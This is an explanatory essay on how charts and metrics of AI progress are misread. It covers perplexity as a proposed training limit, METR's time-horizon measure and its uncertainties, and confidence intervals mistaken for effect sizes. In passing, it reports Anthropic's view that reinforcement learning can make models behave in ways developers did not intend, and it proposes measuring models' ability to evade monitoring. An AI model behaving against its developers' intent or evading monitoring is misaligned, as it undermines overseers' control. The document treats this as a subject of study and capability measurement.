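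Starting every axis at zero does not fully solve the problem. In *Graph Construction* (2019), Witt compared axes that only just fitted the data, axes that ran from 0 to 100, and axes about 1.5 standard deviations long. People judged effect sizes best with the 1.5-standard-deviation axes. The tight axes made all effects look big, and the full axes made them all look small. For an index such as Epoch's, zero is arbitrary, so a bar chart of 150 against 126 is no more accurate when it starts at zero than when it starts at 100.

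#### Exponential growth

People tend to underestimate the future values of exponential growth when they see it without a logarithmic axis. In one task from Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), people saw a pollution index that had risen over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. At the same rate of growth, the answer is about 22,000. In such tasks, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

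Lammers, Crusius and Gast reported a more encouraging result in 2020. They found that Americans underestimated how fast coronavirus cases had been growing, but instructions to watch out for this mistake improved their estimates. The two results may differ because the later participants were thinking about a real process that was constantly in the news.

When a chart shows a fast-growing AI measure, readers will therefore probably underestimate future growth if the axis is linear, and many will misjudge past growth if it is logarithmic.

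### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits on AI

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a measure with very uneven steps to set limits on AI. Its chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would commit to not crossing "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, according to the proposal as quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards before each step up, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported.

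#### What perplexity measures

Language models learn first by *pretraining*, in which they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Testers then give the model text it has not seen and note the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the actual next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

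A large gain in ability can produce only a small fall in the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Suppose one token in 100 determines whether a computer program works. If a new model raises its probability of getting that token right from 10% to 90%, and is no better at the other 99, its loss falls by only 0.022.

By coincidence, the loss of OpenAI's models also fell by 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated this from OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company had tested on its own computer code. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, but the models' abilities may not be growing seven times as fast. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. If the floor were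 0.60, a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 would remove half of the error that a better model could remove.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility and that OpenAI admits its set of test text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the pattern.

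#### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

The most basic limitation is that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

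| Model | Loss (approximate) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 15.5 points apart on AECI. AECI has no natural unit, so readers can't say exactly how large that difference is. *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the organisation, adds that AECI uses mostly internal benchmarks and isn't directly comparable with the public index. But the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 doesn't depend on the size of the steps, because the two measures rank them in opposite orders. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and o3 had the higher score. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

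OpenAI's figures support the objection. Mowshowitz notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone who judged progress by perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of it.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese summary, a company could, at almost no cost, change its training methods so that the loss looked worse but the model was just as capable. Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models behave in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

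Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If the first divides the passage into 100 tokens and the second into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A rule that stops any model with a loss per token below 0.70 would stop only the second. Kaplan likewise warns that each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

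#### How much a limit could still do

Pachocki anticipated part of this criticism by mentioning "other measurements" besides perplexity in the proposal. For these, Kaplan suggests a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A limit on perplexity might also slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially if companies under a limit put all their effort into other kinds of training.

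In principle, an ordinal scale is enough for setting a limit, because a model is either past the limit or not, but deciding where to put the limit is hard. For example, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

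## The time-horizon measure and its misreadings

METR designed the time horizon to avoid scores that nobody can picture. It expresses an AI model's ability as hours of human work, and the chart of its growth became the best-known picture of AI progress and one of the most misread. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's view that people often misinterpreted the chart because its measures are complex. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR as saying that people read too much into it in "a bunch of ways".

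Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, discussed these misreadings in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 note for METR. Knowing how METR calculates the number makes most of them easier to see.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. The task set it used in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a program that sorts data into categories. As Fithian describes the procedure, software engineers make timed attempts at each task, typically about four, and METR discards the times of failed attempts. It combines the remaining times with a geometric mean, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had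 no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Leaving out failed attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR records a two-hour task. Kwa leaves out failed attempts on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

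Each AI model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log odds of success = β × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%.

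Suppose a model gets these results:

| Task length | ln t (in minutes) | Success rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.71 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 4.09 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 hours | 5.48 | 20% | −1.39 |

The log odds fall by 1.39 each time ln t rises by 1.39, so β is 1. They reach zero at one hour, so the time horizon is one hour. Real results never fit a line this exactly, so METR's software finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely.

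The same curve gives a time horizon for any other success rate p, written as a fraction of 1:

time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For this model, the 80% time horizon is 15 minutes and the 90% time horizon is just under 7 minutes. If β were 0.6, success would fall more gradually as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon would still be one hour, but the 80% time horizon would be 6 minutes.

To get a confidence interval, METR draws thousands of random samples from its tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting time-horizon estimates.

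### Whose hours they are

Kwa describes the time horizon as an amount of human labour. The most basic mistake is to read it as how long a model can work alone. A model that spent all night on a task that takes a person four hours would not have a longer time horizon than one that finished it in twenty minutes.

A model's time horizon also depends on whose working times METR used, which were those of skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If METR had instead timed the best engineers at AI companies, who would be faster, every task would count as shorter and every model's time horizon would fall, even though the models would be no less capable.

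Some coverage correctly describes the time horizon in terms of human working time but leaves out the success rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), for example, makes it clear that the week is a human's. But the longest time horizon Kinniment and colleagues reported for a public model, 27 hours, is about two-thirds of a 40-hour week, and the model completes tasks of that length only about half the time.

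### What a 50% success rate is good for

People can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than four hours to a model with a four-hour time horizon. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are serious or hard to detect.

How useful a 50% success rate is depends largely on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a task takes an engineer 16 hours, a model completes it half the time, and checking takes 2 hours. If the engineer tries the model first, the job takes an average of 10 hours: 2 for checking, plus a 50% chance of spending 16 doing it by hand. That saves 6 hours. If checking takes 8 hours, it saves nothing. One estimate in the discussion at Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that a product that sends its output straight to customers needs a success rate between 95% and 99.9%.

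At a given task length, a model seems to pass some tasks nearly every time and fail others nearly every time, so the 50% is probably not an even chance on each task. Fithian looked at repeated attempts by the same model at the same task and found that 83% of these sets were all passes or all fails. If the attempts had been independent, with the chances of success given by the standard curve, the share would have been about 60%. Users who learn which tasks suit the model can therefore do much better than 50%.

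The curve also can't show why success falls as tasks get longer. Each extra hour of work may bring another chance to make a mistake, or longer tasks may be more likely to contain something the model can't do at all. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that time-horizon curves do not reveal how the risk of failure changes during a task. Repeated runs can reveal this, but only under assumptions that METR's data do not verify.

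Journalists who write that AI is "getting twice as good" every few months make a related mistake. According to Kwa, doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A better model may need a person to step in half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Estimating the time people save would require data on how long they spend writing instructions, waiting and checking, which the time horizon does not measure.

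Readers who want a more demanding standard often turn to the 80% time horizon. METR calculates it from the same curve as the 50% time horizon. Because that curve has just two adjustable values, extra successes on very hard tasks make the whole curve shallower, which can lower a model's 80% time horizon even though the model has improved.

METR could not measure a 99% time horizon with its task set. Kwa estimates that doing so would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the entire set contained. Fewer than 1% of those tasks could be faulty. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

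### Work outside the test

METR's tasks are mostly about software, and time horizons for other work can be very different. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar time horizons for mathematics, but ones 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. A model with a time horizon of five hours on software might therefore have a time horizon of 3 to 8 minutes on those computer tasks. Kwa puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

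In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus acknowledges that METR's paper did not claim its findings held for tasks in general. Posts on social media made that claim, and none that Marcus saw mentioned that a graph about software might not apply to other kinds of tasks.

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they require little outside knowledge. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness" common in real work. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the average task has 3.2 of these and none has more than 8. Models do noticeably worse on the messier tasks.

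Human time may also predict difficulty less well on other kinds of tasks. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, where a higher price should roughly mean more hours of work. It found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports results from the company's own staff's work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 46% of the research tasks employees gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% time horizon of perhaps two or three hours on that work, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR reported in the same week. The comparison is rough because employees choose what to delegate and their tasks have no standard marking scheme.

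At an 80% success rate the gap is larger. Faisal gives the time horizons behind Naam's comparison as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were roughly nine hours and six hours. The estimates come from converting scores on a capability index into time horizons, which adds error, but only a very large error would close the gap.

### How exact the estimate is

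METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper bound was about 11 times the lower, and giving the estimate to the minute makes it look much more precise than it is. Kwa writes of having "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

For earlier models, the interval usually extended by a factor of about two in each direction. It widened as models improved, because few of METR's tasks take people longer than a couple of hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same tasks tend to be easy or hard for different models. Still, Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

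The result also depends on how METR analyses the data. Alexander Barry examined this in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which METR published in March 2026. Shortly before that, METR had corrected a mistake that inflated the time horizons of recent models by as much as a quarter. The table shows how several other changes to the analysis affect the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model.

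| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Treat every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The second row is odd because a model that never failed a short task would be better than the real Opus 4.6 but would get a lower 50% time horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make its slope shallower. The shallower slope raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, and METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours that could bring that prediction down. Without those failures, the 50% time horizon falls by three hours, while the 80% time horizon almost doubles to over two hours.

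The private-task figure is lower mainly because it excludes five public machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the figure dropped simply because a few tasks can change it a lot.

Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. This probably inflates the time horizons of the best models, and Barry estimates that correcting for it could reduce them by anywhere from 0 to 60%.

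All the figures in the table are within METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6, whose lower bound was about five hours. They do suggest that 12 hours was too high, but correcting for another weakness would raise the estimate. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts increases models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people failed are probably longer than METR's times suggest.

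### When a tenfold increase is a small step

METR's standard method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship between human time and AI difficulty from the results of 26 models. The estimated curve was close to straight for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the typical half-hour task in METR's set was barely harder for an AI model than the typical two-minute one.

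This is why going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model that moves from 4 minutes to 15 appears on METR's chart to have made almost two doublings of progress, but its chance of success at any given task length may hardly have changed. Fithian's curve also predicted results better than METR's did on tasks left out of the fitting. For some models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, its estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

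The leading models passed the flat stretch long ago, so the finding mostly affects how readers should see the GPT-4 era. But METR's longer tasks may contain another stretch where extra human time adds little difficulty, or one where it adds a great deal. Fithian notes that checks on a straight-line model would miss either.

### Why the trend is more reliable than any one estimate

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the human times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These results are compatible. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, the time horizons of old and new models are all too low by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

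An error of that size also matters less for estimating dates than for estimating time horizons in hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so if time horizons double every 3.6 months, models would reach any given level about four months earlier or later than the chart implies.

Kwa makes the same point about the earliest models. METR can't tell whether GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of half a second or three seconds, but the slope is similar either way. If GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 were the only two points on the chart, the doubling time would be about 5.4 months with the half-second estimate and 6.5 months with the three-second estimate.

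Errors that grow with the length of the task could distort the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in estimating their length could exaggerate or hide a change in the pace of progress in 2025. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look slower than it was. The published data don't show whether this happened.

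METR originally estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The change may be easier to grasp as yearly growth, which rises from 3.3-fold to tenfold. *METR Time Horizons* reported the same shift, from about threefold yearly growth before 2024 to about tenfold, and predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027.

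The past trend provides little evidence about which continuation to expect. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. Kwa is also wary of long extrapolations, because a time horizon of three years could mean that a model can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do one with no contact at all. None of METR's tasks involves working with another person, so its data can't show which is true.

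### The November 2026 results

By early 2026 the old tasks had become too easy. In February, METR explained that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and in May it stopped adding models to the old chart. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from new tasks that take people much longer. The exponential trend continued on the new tasks with checkable answers.

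The new results rely even more on guesses about how long tasks take humans. Faisal reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, whereas METR had usable timings for 71% of the older set. Paying several experts to spend a week on each of dozens of tasks would be very expensive, so this problem will probably get worse as models improve.

METR also added tasks that call for judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that its researchers could use. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at these tasks too. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. But METR has too few of these tasks to measure a trend, so the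 best-known number covers the kind of work AI does best.

### Critics and defenders of the graph

Some critics blame METR's graph as well as its readers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople have spread screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. METR's defenders sometimes answer that other benchmarks show similar trends. Witkin replied, in a discussion at Transformer, that many of those benchmarks also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. If the benchmarks share these weaknesses, their agreement may add little evidence for the trend.

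Another objection is that the time a task takes a human may not reflect how hard it is for a model. A task can take a person a long time because it is tedious, such as checking 500 files for the same error, but may be no harder for a model than checking five. The flat stretch that Fithian found is evidence that something like this happens.

Kwa concedes many of the limitations but stands by the main result. Kwa considers the rate of growth, and the date when it would lead to a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), much more important than the time horizon of any single model. Cotra calls human time the most useful way of making benchmark results intuitive.

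The evidence supports part of this defence. Several reanalyses still find rapid growth, and a commenter on shash42's *how to game the metr plot* points out that many curves other than METR's logistic one also give an exponential trend. But the growth rate has not been constant. Kwa's extrapolation put the one-month time horizon in 2030. A time horizon that starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in less than ten months. Critics are right that the graph can't show how soon AI will replace workers, but if they concluded that progress on software tasks was slower than it looked, they were probably wrong.

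### What an intuitive unit costs

People misread the time horizon by applying their experience of other people to AI models. If a colleague can do a four-hour programming job, we can safely assume that it takes them about four hours, that they can do nearly any one-hour programming job, and that they could make a cup of coffee. None of this is true of an AI model with a four-hour time horizon, but expressing the measure in hours leads readers to assume it.

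Readers don't make these mistakes with a score of 150 on Epoch's index, because the number doesn't resemble anything in ordinary life, but most people learn very little from it for the same reason. By contrast, a reader who knows that a model can do half of a certain set of four-hour programming tasks has a rough idea of which jobs to try it on, even if the true figure is two hours or eight. That advantage is worth keeping even though some readers infer too much.

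One of Fithian's results suggests that the labels in minutes and hours are the weakest part of METR's chart. Besides time horizons, Fithian estimated each model's general ability on these tasks as a unitless score, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's axis. The rescaled scores matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Fithian's improved time horizons did. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' ability at these tasks has grown, even where the labels are wrong.

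Nobody knows how often readers are misled. METR's staff and critics have described the mistakes they noticed, which may not be the most common ones. Their accounts also don't show whether a less familiar unit would have left the same readers better informed.

In some fields, human time may not work as a unit. When METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI models succeeded. Fithian thinks robotics may also need a different measure.

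## Narrow error bars mistaken for large effects

Charts of evaluation results often have error bars, lines that extend above and below each average. Short error bars usually mean that the testers measured the averages precisely. Many readers instead take them to mean that individual results are all close to the average. When two short bars are far apart, these readers conclude that almost everyone in the higher group did better than almost everyone in the lower one, so they imagine a much larger effect than the data support.

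### Precision and variability

The precision of an average depends on its standard error:

standard error = σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual outcomes and n is the number of outcomes in the sample. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side, so it covers about 95% of individual outcomes if they are normally distributed.

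*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) compared how people read the two intervals, using an invented game in which players slide boulders across ice. The standard boulder slides 100 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The table shows how each interval changes as the number of measured slides increases.

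| Slides | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.53 m | 97 to 103 m | 70 to 130 m |
| 1,000 | 0.48 m | 99 to 101 m | 70 to 130 m |
| 10,000 | 0.15 m | 99.7 to 100.3 m | 70 to 130 m |

Collecting a hundred times as much data cuts the standard error to a tenth, but the next slide is as hard to predict as before. A reader would have to multiply the width of the confidence interval for 1,000 slides by √1,000, or about 32, to get the width of the prediction interval. Hofman and colleagues suspected that even sophisticated readers would find this difficult.

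### The boulder game

In *Putting scientific results in perspective*, Kim, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) used the same game in four preregistered experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the United States. Participants imagined competing to slide a boulder farther than Blorg, an equally skilled opponent, and win 250 "Ice Dollars". Blorg always used the standard boulder, but participants could rent a premium one that slid 104 metres on average, with the same standard deviation as the standard boulder.

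The difference of 4 metres gives a Cohen's d of about 0.25, which is typical of effects in psychology and medicine. To find the chance of winning, take one slide with each boulder and subtract. If the slides are independent and normally distributed, the difference between them is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ√2. The probability of superiority is therefore:

P = Φ(d / √2)

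Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. P is 57% when d is 0.25. A player would win 50% of the time with the standard boulder, so the premium boulder adds 7% of 250, or 17.5 Ice Dollars, to their expected winnings. Someone who cared only about expected winnings should pay no more than that.

In the first experiment, 750 people read one of five descriptions of the premium boulder:

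- it slid farther on average
- it slid 4 metres farther on average
- it slid 4% farther on average
- the two averages with their 95% confidence intervals, in words
- the same averages and intervals in words, with a chart

Every group overestimated the chance of winning by more than 15 percentage points on average. The amounts they offered to pay were off by an average of 41 to 66 Ice Dollars, depending on the description. Readers who saw the chart with confidence intervals gave the worst estimates, putting the 57% chance at around 90%.

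Readers of the first three descriptions couldn't have calculated the right answer, because they didn't know how much slides varied. Those who saw the intervals had enough information to calculate it and an explanation of what a confidence interval is, but they overestimated the chance of winning even more. A 90% chance would be correct if d were about 1.8, which would require the premium boulder to slide 28 metres farther on average instead of 4.

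Hofman and colleagues' earlier experiments explain much of this mistake. People who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. In a second experiment, participants also placed 100 virtual balls along a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to land. They placed the averages accurately whichever chart they had seen, but those who had seen confidence intervals put the balls too close together, with an average standard deviation of about 11 metres instead of the true 15.3. Those who had seen prediction intervals spread the balls slightly too widely, with an average of about 17.5 metres.

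Confidence intervals also made it harder to tell a small effect from a large one. Some participants in the second experiment saw a premium boulder that slid 16 metres farther instead of 4, which raises d to 1.0 and the chance of winning to 76%. The average estimate of that chance was only 3 points higher for the 16-metre advantage than for the 4-metre advantage among people who saw confidence intervals, but 10 points higher among those who saw prediction intervals. Many people who saw confidence intervals put the chance close to 100% even for the smaller advantage, so estimates had little room to rise.

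The charts with confidence intervals also had a narrower axis, which alone could have made the gap look bigger. Hofman and colleagues checked this by drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis. The average offer for the weaker boulder fell from 88 to 70 Ice Dollars, still above the 52 offered by people who saw prediction intervals. The narrower axis seems to account for about half of the difference between the two kinds of interval.

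### What corrected the estimates

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues showed 1,800 new participants the chart with confidence intervals and asked for their answers. They then gave most of the participants one more piece of information and let everyone revise.

| Extra information | Effect on error in willingness to pay |
|---|---|
| You would win 57 times out of 100 | Fell by 53% |
| The premium boulder wins about as often as a random 16-year-old American woman is taller than a random 15-year-old | About as good |
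| 95% of slides land between 70 and 130 metres, or 74 and 134 with the premium boulder | About as good |
| The premium boulder wins about as often as 15 February is warmer than 15 January in New York | Significantly less effective |
| The difference is small compared with how much slides vary | Significantly less effective |
| None | Little change |

"About as good" means that the experiment found no statistically significant difference from the first row. The height comparison probably worked because people know roughly how much girls grow at that age. When Kim and colleagues asked participants how often the older girl would be taller, the average answer was within a few points of the true 57%. The word "small", by contrast, leaves readers to decide how small, and someone who has just estimated a 90% chance of winning might think 80% counts as small.

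In a third experiment, combining the 57-in-100 statement with any of the other formats was no better than using it alone. In a fourth, the statement cut errors by 26% to 41% among people who had first seen one of the other four formats.

Even after these corrections, participants offered much more than 17.5 Ice Dollars on average. Kim and colleagues also presented the extra information separately and asked people to reconsider, which few real reports do. Hofman and colleagues had put both intervals in the caption from the start, but this only reduced the gap in offers between people who saw the two kinds of chart from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. Readers may skim over a sentence about variability if they have already drawn a conclusion from a striking chart.

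The same formula works for uplift trials if the scores are roughly normally distributed. Suppose 1,000 people with an AI model average 75 points on a task, 1,000 people without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 20 points. The confidence intervals run from 73.8 to 76.2 and from 68.8 to 71.2, so a chart would show two short error bars with a clear gap between them. But d is 0.25 again, and a random person with the model would outscore a random person without it only 57% of the time. In the trial of an AI tutor that lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations, a random student without the tutor would outscore a random student with it about 60% of the time.

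This probability is not the share of people the AI model helps. If the model added exactly 5 points to everyone's score, it would help everyone, but the probability of superiority would still be 57%, because people's scores differ so much for other reasons.

### Whether expertise protects readers

The participants in the boulder experiments were members of the public, many of whom had probably rarely seen an error bar. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues tested medical professionals, professional data scientists and university faculty in three randomized experiments. These experts also overestimated treatment effects when charts showed only how precisely researchers had estimated the averages. Of these groups, data scientists are probably the closest to the people who build and test AI models.

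Economists made a similar mistake with tables. Soyer and Hogarth (2010), in *Econometrics and decision making*, gave 257 academic economists the results of an invented statistical analysis of how X affects Y. In one version, each extra unit of X raised Y by 1.001 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.936 to 1.067. Soyer and Hogarth asked for the probability that a person with an X of 1 would have a Y above 0.936. The correct answer was 51%, because individuals varied so much that 0.936 was barely below the middle of the range. But 60% of the economists who saw this version in the usual format gave an answer above 80%. They had treated the interval for the average effect as the range of individual results.

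Other economists saw data in which X explained only a quarter of the variation in Y instead of half, but their answers were much the same. Adding a graph of the individual data points and a measure of their spread helped somewhat, though about half of the economists still ignored the spread. Those who saw only the graph were the most accurate, even though many complained that they didn't have enough information.

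Senior professors did no better than junior ones, and economists who often used this kind of analysis did no better than those who rarely did. Specialist training seems to have helped. Among economists who saw the statistics, 64% of the statistics specialists and 51% of the econometricians answered correctly, compared with 35% overall. Only 9% of the economists Soyer and Hogarth contacted completed the survey, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

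Researchers also have trouble reading error bars. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers adjusted a chart until the difference between two averages looked just statistically significant. The 473 responses suggested that many didn't properly distinguish a confidence interval from a standard error bar, which is about half as wide. Hermer, Irwin and colleagues (2023) found in *How prior and p-value heuristics are used when interpreting data* that researchers at every level of experience were more likely to say an ambiguous graph showed a strong result if it came with a p-value, the usual measure of statistical significance.

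Expertise therefore protects readers somewhat, mainly those trained in the relevant statistics. None of these studies tested AI researchers reading AI results, but they are probably not immune to the error.

### A two-point lead on 10,000 questions

Benchmarks with thousands of questions produce narrow error bars, unlike METR's time horizons. Suppose two AI models answer the same 10,000 questions, and one gets 82% right and the other 80%. If the two models' successes are independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is:

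√(0.82 × 0.18 / 10,000 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0055

The standard error of the difference between the two models is 0.55 percentage points. The 2-point lead is about 3.6 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this big would appear only about 3 times in 10,000. Suzuki points out in *Presenting the Probabilities of Different Effect Sizes* (2022) that with a large enough sample, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant.

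The better model still has only a slight advantage on any one question. It succeeds where the other fails on 0.82 × 0.20, or 16.4%, of the questions. The other model succeeds where it fails on 0.18 × 0.80, or 14.4%. On the remaining 69.2% they are either both right or both wrong. If each tie counts as half a win, the better model's probability of superiority is 51%. (The formula with Φ doesn't apply here, because an answer is either right or wrong and so isn't normally distributed.)

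Two models' results are probably correlated, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The table shows the same 2-point lead at increasing levels of correlation.

| Correlation | Only the better model is right | Only the other model is right | Same result | At least one is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 69.2% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% | 6.7% | 84.6% | 88.7% |
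| About 0.94 (the maximum) | 2% | 0% | 98% | 82% |

The first two columns of results always differ by 2 points, but the practical meaning of that lead depends heavily on the correlation. With no correlation, the weaker model solves 1,440 questions that the better one fails, so it would be worth trying both if someone could check the answers. At the maximum correlation, the weaker model solves none of the questions that the better one fails. Real models probably fall somewhere in between, since Kwa observed that the same tasks in METR's tests tend to be easy or hard for different models.

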